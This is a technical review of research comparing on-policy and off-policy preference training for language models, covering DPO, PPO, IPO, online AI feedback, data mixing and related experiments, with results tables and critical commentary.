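Samples also become off-policy when the learner takes several gradient steps on the same batch. This was less harmful than staleness. In Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one. Best-of-N training did better with two passes than with one, but many more passes made it worse.

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's safeguard against outdated samples, which best-of-N training lacks. Best-of-N training keeps raising the probability of old responses, which pulls the policy back towards the version that generated them and reduces exploration. Moderate reuse of samples can therefore reduce the amount of sampling needed, particularly with an algorithm that limits the influence of old data.

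### The negative gradient

Tajwar and colleagues use the term negative gradient for the part of the DPO update that lowers the probability of rejected responses. Reinforcement learning has one too, because algorithms such as PPO usually subtract the average reward, which lowers the probability of responses with below-average reward. RWR and best-of-N training have none, because they only train the model to imitate responses.

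The team tested the negative gradient without on-policy sampling by comparing methods on fixed datasets. DPO clearly beat supervised training on the chosen responses in Min Length and Skew Length, and the two performed similarly in Mode Length. In the bandit problem, adding a term that lowered the probability of the losing responses made best-of-N training perform as well as the contrastive method IPO. DPO also produced larger gains in gold reward on AlpacaFarm and on UltraFeedback, where the policy was Mistral-7B and the gold scores came from a 13-billion-parameter reward model.

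A negative gradient widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses, but it doesn't guarantee that chosen responses become more likely. DPO lowered the probability of both with Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, but with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback it made chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. The researchers suggest that the UltraFeedback pairs were easier to separate because they often came from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The two runs also differed in model size and starting policy, so they don't isolate the cause. In the bandit problem, where the researchers varied only the number of prompts, IPO made chosen responses more likely when there were few prompts and less likely when there were many.

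On-policy DPO combines fresh samples with a negative gradient. The results below are from runs trained until they stopped improving. The bandit column uses the reward that peaks at token 70, and the ideal response in the length tasks is empty.

| Method | Bandit reward | Response length, Min Length | Response length, Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| On-policy RWR | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
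| On-policy PPO | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The combination matched or beat every other method. But on-policy sampling alone did not always beat offline training. In both length tasks, offline DPO had a better average than on-policy PPO or RWR. In Min Length, fresh samples cut DPO's training time from 1.3 hours to 0.4 but did not improve its final result. In Skew Length, offline DPO stopped at a worse solution on average than DPO with fresh samples, but Tajwar and colleagues give an uncertainty of 14.0 around the length of 11.8, so this difference is weak evidence.

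On-policy sampling therefore helps most when good responses are rare under the reference policy but the reward model can still score them correctly. This requires preference data that include responses outside the reference policy's usual output. When good responses are already common and the dataset includes them, offline supervised training can be enough. In a simplified bandit with one-token responses, supervised best-of-N training outperformed IPO on the reward function that peaked near the reference policy's most likely tokens.

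### Mode-seeking and mode-covering objectives

Tajwar and colleagues explain the benefits of on-policy sampling and negative gradients by a shared tendency to concentrate probability quickly on a few good responses. Let π* be the optimal policy for the KL-penalised reward objective. Expressing the reward in terms of π* turns the objective into

−β · KL(π ‖ π*) + constant.

Reinforcement learning with fresh samples minimises the reverse KL divergence, which averages log[π(y|x)/π*(y|x)] over the policy's own responses. A good response that the policy never generates adds nothing to this average, so the policy can score fairly well without it. An objective with this property is called mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in a distribution.

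Weighted imitation of a fixed dataset minimises the forward KL divergence from q, the dataset's distribution after reweighting by reward, to the policy π. This divergence is the average of log[q(y|x)/π(y|x)] over responses from q, so it becomes very large if the policy gives almost no probability to a response that is common under q. The objective is therefore mode-covering, meaning that it pushes the policy to give some probability to every good response.

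Suppose a prompt has two equally good responses, A and B, and one bad response, C. The target q gives them 45%, 45% and 10%, while the current policy p gives them 20%, 2% and 78%. Each response has its own adjustable score, or logit, and the policy converts the logits into probabilities. With a step size η, one gradient step changes the logits by

- η · (q − p) for the forward KL divergence;
- η · p · [log(q/p) + KL(p ‖ q)] for the reverse KL divergence.

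With η = 1, three steps give these results:

| | Good response A | Good response B | Bad response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20.0% | 2.0% | 78.0% |
| Forward KL | 52.4% | 13.1% | 34.5% |
| Reverse KL | 69.4% | 3.4% | 27.2% |
| Target | 45.0% | 45.0% | 10.0% |

The reverse KL update includes a factor of p, so response B, which the policy rarely writes, changes slowly, and response A gains most of the probability that C loses. After three steps, the policy gives a good response 73% of the time, compared with 65% under forward KL, but the lead shrinks to about 2.4 points after two more steps. Both methods eventually reach the same target, but the difference matters because developers usually stop training early and because reverse KL temporarily reduces variety.

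Tajwar and colleagues argue that offline DPO is also mode-seeking, even though it doesn't minimise the reverse KL divergence. Because probabilities must sum to one, the probability that rejected responses lose goes to other responses, mostly ones the policy already favours. Tajwar and colleagues prove that for suitably chosen pairs a negative gradient widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses at least as fast as imitation alone. The result isn't guaranteed for every dataset, and they acknowledge that they have no statistical theory of the negative gradient. The responses that gain probability can also be bad, but with on-policy sampling they are likely to appear in the next batch, where the labeller can mark them down.

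### Drift as a budget

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared online and offline training with the same loss, IPO, which trains the policy to separate the two responses in a pair by a fixed margin relative to the reference model. They used four public preference datasets: OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

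The team trained an 11-billion-parameter T5X model on the original human comparisons to serve as the gold reward, then used it to relabel every pair. They trained offline policies directly on these labels. For online training, they fitted a 770-million-parameter proxy preference model to the same relabelled pairs and used it to judge fresh samples from the policy. Most policies also had 770 million parameters. To evaluate each trained policy, the team used the gold model to compare it on 2,048 prompts with a fixed opponent trained online with the gold model as judge.

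This design favours the offline method in two ways. The offline policy learned directly from the gold labels, whereas the online policy learned from a smaller model's imitation of them. The researchers also tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths offline, but used only one set of hyperparameters online.

Methods can reach the same quality after very different amounts of drift from the starting policy, so the team compared their win rates at equal KL divergence from it. On all four datasets, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew, which is the usual pattern of overoptimization. Online training generally had a higher win rate at the same divergence, and a higher peak. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. This comparison doesn't account for computation, and online training uses more of it because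 it needs a separate preference model and constant sampling.

### Testing coverage and response quality

The first hypothesis was that online training works better because an evolving policy produces more varied responses than a fixed dataset contains. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000 over 4,000 steps of 32 pairs each, and used them with the proxy model's labels as an offline dataset. Training a second policy on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run almost exactly, since it starts from the same weights and makes the same updates. The researchers then shuffled the pairs, changing only their order.

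Shuffling removed most of the advantage. The policy trained on shuffled data did little better than one trained on the ordinary offline dataset, even though it had trained on the same data as the online policy. The possible exception was Chatbot Arena, where shuffled data came much closer to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm on any task where the team reported it, which suggests that samples need only be approximately on-policy. Tajwar and colleagues found that learning was slower with samples a few updates old, but they compared policies after the same number of updates, and a method can learn more slowly and still reach the same quality for a given amount of drift.

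The second hypothesis was that offline training does worse because of the quality of its responses. A good online policy generates better responses than those in the original dataset, so the team sampled both sides of each pair from the final online policy and labeled them with the gold model. Offline training on this dataset for 20,000 steps, five times the standard length, produced a policy only slightly better than the starting one. Its win rate stayed low, although the policy that generated the data had a very high one.

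Tang and colleagues present this as a failure of existing theory, which describes the ideal offline policy as an improvement on the policy that generated the data. They attribute the failure to the theory's assumption that the data include every possible response. However, in the formula they cite, the ideal policy is the starting policy reweighted towards responses that beat those in the dataset, with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Such a policy need not be better than the one that generated the data, though one would expect a larger gain than the experiment produced.

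### Better classifiers, worse writers

The third hypothesis was that offline policies perform poorly because they classify preference pairs less accurately than the preference models that guide online training. Contrastive training makes a policy a classifier that predicts the response with the higher implicit reward will be preferred.

The results supported the first part of this hypothesis. Proxy preference models reached about 70% to 90% accuracy on their training pairs, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. The proxy models had a design advantage because they processed both responses together, whereas a policy scores each separately. They remained more accurate on pairs from the online run, although their accuracy fell as the policy drifted.

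But higher classification accuracy did not make a policy write better responses. Offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the preference dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies classified just under 50% correctly yet wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy correlated little with win rate. The policies also did no better than chance at ranking pairs of their own responses, even after online training.

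Razin and colleagues proved that a policy can learn to rank responses correctly without becoming much more likely to write the good ones. Tang and colleagues found that the chosen responses in the dataset became less likely in every kind of run, with the largest drop in offline runs. An online policy trains on responses it currently writes, so a correct update directly changes what users see. Its response distribution shifts as soon as it makes progress on one batch, so it has little opportunity to become a good classifier of any fixed dataset.

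Other work finds the same mismatch. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs a case in which a policy with a DPO loss of 0.51 wins 54% of comparisons with the original model, while another with a worse loss of 0.78 wins 67%. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) finds that most leading preference-tuned models of the time ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. It also finds that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together while a policy is close to the reference model, so accuracy is a more useful guide to win rate early in training than later.

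### Changing the loss and the size of the model

The fourth hypothesis was that contrastive losses cause the gap between online and offline training, whatever the source of the samples. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with Best-of-2 training, which imitates the chosen response in each pair and ignores the rejected one. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets they report. On the third, Chatbot Arena, the gap disappeared, and offline training was slightly ahead at high KL divergence.

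With this loss, however, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage explains the gap much better for imitation than for IPO. A plausible reason, which neither study tests directly, is that good responses are worth imitating in any order, whereas lowering the probability of a bad response is most useful when the current policy produces it. If so, the negative gradient is the part of the update that depends most on fresh samples.

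Variations on the contrastive loss seem to matter less. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants of DPO on school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five runs per variant. Only SimPO differed significantly from standard DPO, and it performed worse.

The last hypothesis was that larger policies would close the gap between online and offline training. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiments with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, keeping the same proxy preference model. On two of three tasks, training on shuffled online data came much closer to matching online training as the policy grew, so coverage may explain more of the gap in large models. The gap between online and ordinary offline training also shrank, but much more slowly, and they couldn't tell whether it would level off.

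The 2026 mathematics study found a different trend in small models. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, online reinforcement learning scored 32.45%, slightly below the best offline methods, and cost 46 times as much. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning. The proposed explanation is that only the larger model wrote enough correct solutions to learn from. This qualifies the conclusion of Tajwar and colleagues that on-policy sampling helps when good responses are rare, because the policy must still find some of them. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) likewise describes online preference optimisation as reshaping a model's existing behaviour, within the limits of what the model can produce.

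### Why data near the starting policy helped

Tang and colleagues found no single explanation, so they looked for the property of an offline dataset that most improved training. They generated new pairs from the supervised starting policy and from online policies saved after 800 and 4,000 steps, then labeled them all with the gold model.

| Source of the two responses | Close to the starting policy | Result of offline training |
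|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Yes, because the starting policy had trained on these responses | Among the best |
| Starting policy and 800-step policy | One side | Among the best |
| 800-step policy and 4,000-step policy | No | Worse |
| 4,000-step policy on both sides | No | Worse |

Pairing responses from policies of different ability gives a clear contrast, but that contrast didn't help when both responses were far from the starting policy. Pairs with at least one response from the starting policy did better, probably because they are partly on-policy when training begins. The first updates then change the probability of responses that the policy writes, as they do early in an online run. The benefit should fade as the policy moves away from the data.

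Public datasets may not be this close to the starting policy. On 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* found that every starting policy it tested tended to assign higher probability to its own responses than to the dataset's. In the DeepMind study, the original datasets were close to the starting policy only because the team had first fine-tuned that policy on both responses in every pair.

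### Do the results contradict the coverage theorems?

The shuffling experiment seems to conflict with theorems in which coverage determines how well a learner can do, partly because "coverage" has two meanings. Tang and colleagues use it for the collection of pairs in a dataset, whereas in the theorems it refers to how the probability that a policy gives a response compares with the probability that the data source gives it.

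The guarantee that Song and colleagues prove for offline DPO requires this ratio to be bounded for every possible policy. A dataset of 128,000 pairs from one sequence of policies falls far short of that condition. It covers the responses that the online policy wrote as it improved, but a policy trained on the shuffled pairs develops differently and can drift towards responses that the dataset lacks, with no fresh samples to reveal the drift. The theorem doesn't guarantee success under these conditions, so the poor result doesn't refute it.

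These results are harder to reconcile with the work of Kim and colleagues, who assume that each round finds the policy that best fits its data. The best fit to a fixed dataset doesn't depend on the order of the pairs. The shuffled dataset contains all the informative pairs from late in the online run, so under similar assumptions a learner that finds the best fit should do well on it. A real network learns in small steps, and when the data are shuffled it trains on many of those late pairs while it is still close to the starting policy. The dataset from the 4,000-step policy failed under the same conditions.

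The theorem therefore concerns how much information the comparisons contain, while the experiment tests how much of that information gradient descent can use along a particular path. The experiment also takes its labels from a proxy instead of drawing fresh ones from the true source of preferences, as the theorem does. Coverage can limit the best possible result, while the order of the data determines how close training gets to it. Shuffled data gives better results with larger policies, which fits this interpretation because larger networks may be better at fitting pairs in any order.

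### Limits of the 2024 experiments and later tests

A gold model makes errors measurable, but it is a simplified stand-in for people. Its answers are consistent, and in the DeepMind study the proxy was a smaller model of the same family, so the gold model's preferences may have been easier for it to learn than human ones. The gold model was also trained on human comparisons of ordinary responses, so when a policy's responses are very different from these, a high gold score may partly reflect the gold model's mistakes. The length tasks are even more artificial, since a policy can earn a perfect score with an empty response.

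The models in these experiments are old and small by current standards. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test state-of-the-art models. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study the effect of reward model quality. On-policy sampling helped least when the model already wrote good responses, as a modern model may for many prompts. On hard tasks, good responses may still be rare.

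*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) is the closest later work to a replication, though it uses a newer model and a different design. It compares online and offline versions of three methods, including DPO, for training Llama3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions. Against a frontier model, the online versions won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as the offline ones, so the gap also appears in a model several times larger than most of the 2024 policies.

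Liu and colleagues then matched the results of online training using only the same offline data, by making two changes to the training procedure. Every few steps, they replaced the reference model with a recent version of the policy. They also stopped a token from influencing the update when its probability under the policy had moved too far from its probability under the reference model. On mathematical reasoning, a similar procedure allowed the policy to generate new samples up to 64 times less often without losing accuracy.

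The method worked only if the starting reference model gave the offline responses a high enough average probability per token, which agrees with the DeepMind finding about data near the starting policy. This result also extends the earlier one on sample reuse, where PPO's safeguard against outdated samples made repeated updates harmless. These results suggest that exact on-policy sampling is one way to keep updates relevant to what the policy writes, and that carefully selecting and clipping other data can sometimes replace it.

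Liu and colleagues offer an explanation based on prospect theory, a psychological model of how people misjudge probabilities when they gamble. They argue that on-policy samples come closer than arbitrary offline data to people's perception of what a model is likely to produce. This assumes that people misjudge the probabilities of text in the same way as those of money prizes, and the paper's training results don't establish that assumption.

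On-policy sampling can also fail to correct a poor starting policy. *PILAF* (2025) ran online DPO from a policy that had overfitted a fixed off-policy dataset. With ordinary on-policy sampling, the policy moved rapidly away from the reference while its reward gains shrank. A different method of choosing which responses to compare achieved a higher reward with less drift, even though both methods collected new labels at every step.

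## Training comparisons of on-policy and off-policy preference data

In full training runs, the benefit of on-policy data varies more than the controlled experiments suggest. When researchers replaced responses from a public dataset with the policy's own, one chat model improved three times as much from one round of DPO, while another improved less than half as much. These runs are closer to practice because they use open-ended requests and people or strong language models as judges, but they also tend to change several things at once.

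### Online AI feedback

Guo and colleagues tested the strictest form of on-policy training in 2024. Their method, online AI feedback, collects new pairs from the policy at every step and has a prompted judge label them. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the extra-small model in Google's PaLM 2 family, and the judge was PaLM 2-L, the large one. As a baseline, they trained the same starting model offline on existing human comparisons for three tasks: summarising online posts, giving helpful answers and avoiding harmful ones.

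Three human raters scored the responses from 1 to 5 and picked the best one. The team first selected the best version of each model, so offline DPO's late collapse doesn't explain the results.

| Task | Online DPO preferred | Tie | Offline DPO preferred | Quality, online | Quality, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
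| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

Other losses gave similar results. On summarisation, raters preferred online IPO to offline IPO in 65% of comparisons, and online SLiC to offline SLiC in 71%. SLiC uses a loss that stops separating the two responses once the margin is large enough. When raters chose among summaries from online DPO, offline DPO and two reinforcement learning methods, they picked online DPO 58% of the time. Online DPO produced longer summaries, which raters often favour, but it also scored higher than the other methods among summaries of similar length.

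However, the labeller changed along with the responses, since the offline policy learned from human labels and the online policy from PaLM 2-L's. When Guo and colleagues instead used PaLM 2-XS, which was no larger than the policy, as the judge, the summarisation score fell from 3.95 to 3.41, slightly below offline DPO. Fresh responses may have compensated for a weaker judge, or they may have contributed little. Finding out would require training offline on the original responses with labels from PaLM 2-L, which the main experiments did not do.

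Another comparison kept the sampling on-policy but replaced the prompted judge with a reward model trained on AI labels. The resulting policy won less than 30% of the time against the policy trained with the prompted judge, so the labeller matters even when the policy writes every response. But a judge doesn't have to be stronger than the policy to be useful. PaLM 2-S improved when the smaller PaLM 2-XS judged its responses, though less than when PaLM 2-L did. In principle the policy could also judge itself, but whether its labels would be reliable is a separate question.

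A prompted judge also makes it easy to change what the model is trained to do. Asking the judge to favour short or very short helpful answers cut the average length from about 120 tokens to 90 and 40, respectively. Quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26, still above the starting model's 3.19. Behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 training steps and 256,000 samples, far too many for one person to label.

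### Cheaper approximations

Two methods from 2024, WPO and BPO, try to keep some of the benefit without sampling new responses at every step.

Weighted preference optimization (WPO) reuses old preference pairs but gives more weight to those the current policy is more likely to write. An exact correction would weight each response by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. This ratio is unstable for long responses. If the policy gives each token 1.1 times the probability the other model did, the ratio for a 200-token response is about 190 million.

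WPO instead averages over tokens. In its basic form, it weights each response by the geometric mean of its token probabilities under the policy, then multiplies the loss for a pair by both weights. A pair whose responses both have a mean token probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.64, about 2.6 times the weight of 0.25 it would get if both means were 0.5. WPO can only reweight existing pairs, so it cannot correct a common mistake of the policy that no pair in the dataset contains.

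BPO collects new data occasionally. It keeps the policy close to the model that generated the latest batch, called the behaviour model, by using that model as the reference in the loss. This also changes how strongly the policy learns from each new pair. If an earlier round taught the policy to prefer the chosen response by a margin of 3 relative to the original reference, the DPO gradient weight with that reference would be only 0.05. With the behaviour model as the reference, the margin starts at 0 and the weight at 0.5.

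WPO gives more weight to old data that resemble the policy's output, while BPO limits how far the policy moves away from recent data. Liu and colleagues later combined similar techniques in a procedure that matched online training.

### Three models and two rounds

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) made the most informative comparison of response sources, in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, published at ICLR 2026. They trained each of three models for two rounds, using every combination of on-policy and off-policy data. They kept the labeller fixed, which removes the main difficulty with the study of online AI feedback.

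The models differed in their prior training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had received supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B, had received only supervised fine-tuning on chat data. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, was a pretrained model that the team fine-tuned on the same kind of data for one epoch.

The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, which contains responses from many models, including GPT-4. For the on-policy pairs, the team sampled two responses per prompt from the current policy before each round. PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds of pair. Each round started with the current policy as the reference, following the recommendation in BPO for on-policy data. The results are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts and uses a GPT-4 model as the judge.

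| Preference data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

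For Llama-3, on-policy data gave the larger gain from every starting point. For Zephyr, on-policy data worked well only after off-policy data had improved the model. Off-policy data followed by on-policy data gave the best result by more than 9 points, whereas the reverse order did worse than two rounds of off-policy data.

Phi-2's win rate fell 1.6 points in its first on-policy round. At win rates near 5%, sampling error on 805 prompts is about 0.8 points for each score, so that drop alone is weak evidence. But the two other weak models the team tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, also did better with off-policy data from every starting point. Across the three models, off-policy data gave better results in all nine comparisons, though several of the gaps were well under a point.

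Part of the on-policy advantage in the second round may come from having new pairs. The study has one off-policy dataset, so a second off-policy round appears to repeat the same pairs, while a second on-policy round uses new responses. Off-policy data improved Llama-3 by 3.1 points in the first round, by 2.3 after an on-policy round, and by 0.1 after an off-policy round. For Zephyr, the gains were 12.7, 8.5 and 3.0 points.

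Zephyr's first-round result may also reflect its short initial answers. Its average response length rose from 824 to 1,903 after off-policy training but only to 1,278 after on-policy training. Controlling for length doesn't rule out this explanation, because longer answers can also be more complete. If Zephyr rarely wrote full answers at first, pairs of its own responses would seldom include one. This fits the earlier finding that on-policy learning needs the policy to produce at least some good responses.

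### Testing the explanation by stages

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing preference training into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the policy has not yet learned what good responses look like and benefits from diverse data. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it benefits more from high-quality data close to what the labeller prefers. On this account, Llama-3 starts in the second stage, Phi-2 stays in the first, and Zephyr moves from the first to the second after off-policy training.

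They also propose a way to tell which stage a policy is in. Suppose there is an ideal text distribution π_G whose probabilities match the labeller's preferences:

P*(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(log π_G(y₁|x) − log π_G(y₂|x)).

The better source of training data is therefore the one whose ranking of responses by probability is closer to the labeller's ranking. Nobody can calculate the probability of a response under the mixture of models behind UltraFeedback, so the team assumes that each source always gives its own responses higher probability than the other source's. For the policies, this assumption held in 84% to 97% of the comparisons the team checked.

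With that assumption, agreement with the labeller reduces to a simple count. For each prompt, the labeller compares two responses from the policy with two from the dataset, making four comparisons. If the policy's responses win more than half of them overall, the algorithm chooses on-policy data, and otherwise it chooses off-policy data. Running it on 2,000 prompts costs about 3% as much as one training epoch. (The printed formula for the score puts the dataset's wins in the numerator, but the algorithm and the reported results fit the policy's share.)

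Including experiments with the SLiC loss and the two extra models, the paper compares the sources in 24 cases, and the score correctly predicted the better one in 22. That is a useful record for a test that takes so little compute, but it is less impressive than it sounds because Llama-3 was always above the threshold, the three weakest models were always below it, and only Zephyr was sometimes above and sometimes below.

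In one of the two failures, Zephyr scored 0.58 after an on-policy round of DPO, but off-policy data then improved the model by 8.5 points and on-policy data by only 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's responses, which won 46% of length-controlled comparisons with the off-policy ones. But the score also compares quality, with PairRM as the judge, so the explanation amounts to a disagreement between two judges about which responses are better.

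The other failure was much larger. With the SLiC loss, Llama-3 scored 0.66 after an off-policy round, yet an on-policy round cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. There was no such collapse with DPO. The loss can evidently matter more than the stage, and a test that only compares responses cannot detect this.

To test the roles of diversity and quality, the team trained Zephyr on off-policy preference pairs in which Llama-3 wrote both responses.

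| Source of pairs | Gain from Zephyr's starting model | Gain after an off-policy round |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Llama-3 | 5.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Zephyr's current policy | 5.6 points | 12.5 points |

In the first round, Llama-3's responses helped no more than Zephyr's own. A GPT-4 judge preferred Llama-3's responses to the chosen UltraFeedback responses in 59% of length-controlled comparisons, so higher quality wasn't enough. Sun and colleagues conclude that UltraFeedback helped because it was more diverse. They measure diversity by the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, but this gap measures contrast within each pair. UltraFeedback also pairs responses from models of different ability, so the benefit may come from clearer differences in quality instead of a wider range of responses.

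The second round offers some evidence that on-policy sampling helps by itself. Zephyr's win rate was by then 20.8%, below Llama-3's 24.6%, but training Zephyr on its own responses improved it more than training it on Llama-3's, so higher response quality cannot explain the result. The advantage appears only after adjusting for length, since the unadjusted win rates of the two trained policies were 36.9% and 37.0%.

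The stage account is best treated as a practical rule of checking whether the policy already writes better responses than those in the available dataset before collecting on-policy data. The experiments don't establish two distinct stages, and the paper describes the change as continuous.

### Task type and mixed data

A developer can use different sources for different prompts. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) compared on-policy data, off-policy data and an equal mixture of the two. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. A 27-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork labelled all the responses.

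For on-policy data, they sampled several responses per prompt from the starting policy and paired the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. They did not sample again during training. They trained with every method for one epoch on the same number of pairs, using prompts from either UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2, another public preference dataset. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

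| Method | Tülu, UltraFeedback | Tülu, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.5% | 8.5% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| Off-policy DPO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| On-policy DPO | 15.2% | 15.3% | 27.3% | 25.1% |
| HyPO | 18.1% | 18.2% | 27.9% | 27.2% |
| SimpleMix | 20.6% | 21.1% | 29.4% | 29.1% |

On-policy and off-policy DPO differed by less than one point in every column, but the mixture beat both. The abstract reports an average improvement of 6.03 over the single-source methods, but this matches only the Tülu results; the average over both models is about 4.5 points. The mixture also beat HyPO, which trains on off-policy pairs and uses on-policy samples only to limit drift.

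The differences were small on average but larger on individual tasks. With Llama-3.1, on-policy data did better by 5.7 points on mathematics prompts and 7.0 points on coding. Off-policy data did better by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 points on personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi found no sign that response length explained the pattern. They suggest that on-policy sampling suits tasks with objective answers, while varied off-policy responses help where people's preferences differ.

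This is plausible, but the evidence comes from parts of an 805-prompt benchmark, so each category contains relatively few prompts. The mathematics and coding scores also measure a judge's preferences rather than whether the answers are correct. Tang and colleagues provide some independent support, as they found a smaller online advantage on general chatbot conversations than on summarisation or helpfulness.

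Li and Khashabi's results differ from the Llama-3 results of Sun and colleagues, although both studies used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, UltraFeedback prompts and the same benchmark, and both started from a win rate of about 24.5%. One round of on-policy DPO raised the win rate to 34.0% in one study and 27.3% in the other. The studies used different model releases, training settings and labellers, so the cause of the 6.7-point gap is unclear. The gap is larger than any difference Li and Khashabi found between on-policy and off-policy DPO, whose overall win rates were within one point of each other in every comparison.

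The labellers may also rank the two sources differently. PairRM ranked Llama-3's own responses above UltraFeedback's in 62% of comparisons. In the later study, the Skywork model gave the mixed data an average reward of −3.4, compared with −9.4 for responses sampled from Llama-3.1 at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random the sampling is). This suggests that it scored the outside responses much higher. If so, the mixture may have worked partly because it contained better responses, and not only because the two sources complemented each other.

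Making the policy's own responses more varied did not by itself improve the win rate. Li and Khashabi tried temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, which gave win rates of 26.9%, 26.8% and 26.2%. Prompting the model for different responses gave 21.4%. The average reward of the responses also fell, so the added variety came largely from worse responses.

They also tested ways to filter the off-policy data, keeping between 10% and 50% of the pairs. At every size except 50%, choosing the pairs with the highest total reward worked better than choosing those with the greatest contrast, the least similar responses or the highest probability under the policy. The result for the probability filter seems to count against the idea behind WPO, but this filter added up log-probabilities over whole responses, which favours short ones. WPO averages over tokens to avoid that problem.

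Training on equal parts of on-policy and off-policy data gave the best average result for both models, although the spread of results showed no clear pattern. Keeping only the best 40% of the off-policy pairs and mixing them with an equal amount of on-policy data improved performance further.

### Keeping the preference model without the new responses

Mixing on-policy and off-policy data assumes that the on-policy responses add something useful. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* examines how much of that benefit remains when one keeps iterative DPO's separate preference model but drops the new responses.

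The controlled experiments used Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, three rounds of training, and prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A gold reward model based on Mistral-7B-Instruct relabelled the comparisons and evaluated the results. The separate preference model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, so it had no advantage in size or earlier training. It still judged generated responses more accurately than the DPO policy's implicit reward did.

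The team then built an offline method, DP3O, which works in two steps. It fits a preference model to the original comparisons, then uses that model's probabilities as soft labels for the same pairs. Standard DPO treats every chosen response as the certain winner. If p is the soft probability that it wins and m is the DPO margin, the usual cross-entropy loss for soft labels is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m).

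The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − p, where p is the soft label, so the pair stops changing the policy when σ(m) equals p. For p = 0.73, this happens at a margin of about 1. With a hard label of 1, the derivative never reaches zero, even if most people would consider the two responses almost equally good. DP3O can blend the hard and soft labels, which limits the damage if the preference model is inaccurate.

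DP3O needs no new responses from the policy, yet it performed about as well as iterative DPO on chat and other benchmarks and cut training time by about 42%. This adds to the evidence from Swamy and colleagues' accuracy comparisons that some gains credited to on-policy sampling come from the preference model.

The source of responses can still matter. In the second round of the Zephyr experiment, PairRM labelled all the pairs and the loss function stayed the same, but the gains ranged from 3.0 to 12.5 points. Better labels can recover part of the benefit when the existing pairs are informative, but they cannot add responses that the dataset lacks.

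### Learning from pairs of weak responses

The strongest challenge to on-policy training comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), who argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy can improve by learning the difference, or delta, between two responses even if it already writes better responses than either. Neither response needs to come from the policy or from a stronger model.

The first experiment removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in Chatbot Arena. DPO on the remaining pairs, which matched weak responses with weaker ones, raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered it to 56.1.

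A simpler experiment shows why this is possible. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per response. Supervised training on responses with three sections reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three sections in the preferred response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, and the model made almost every word a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, while pairs with equal numbers of sections left it near the starting value.

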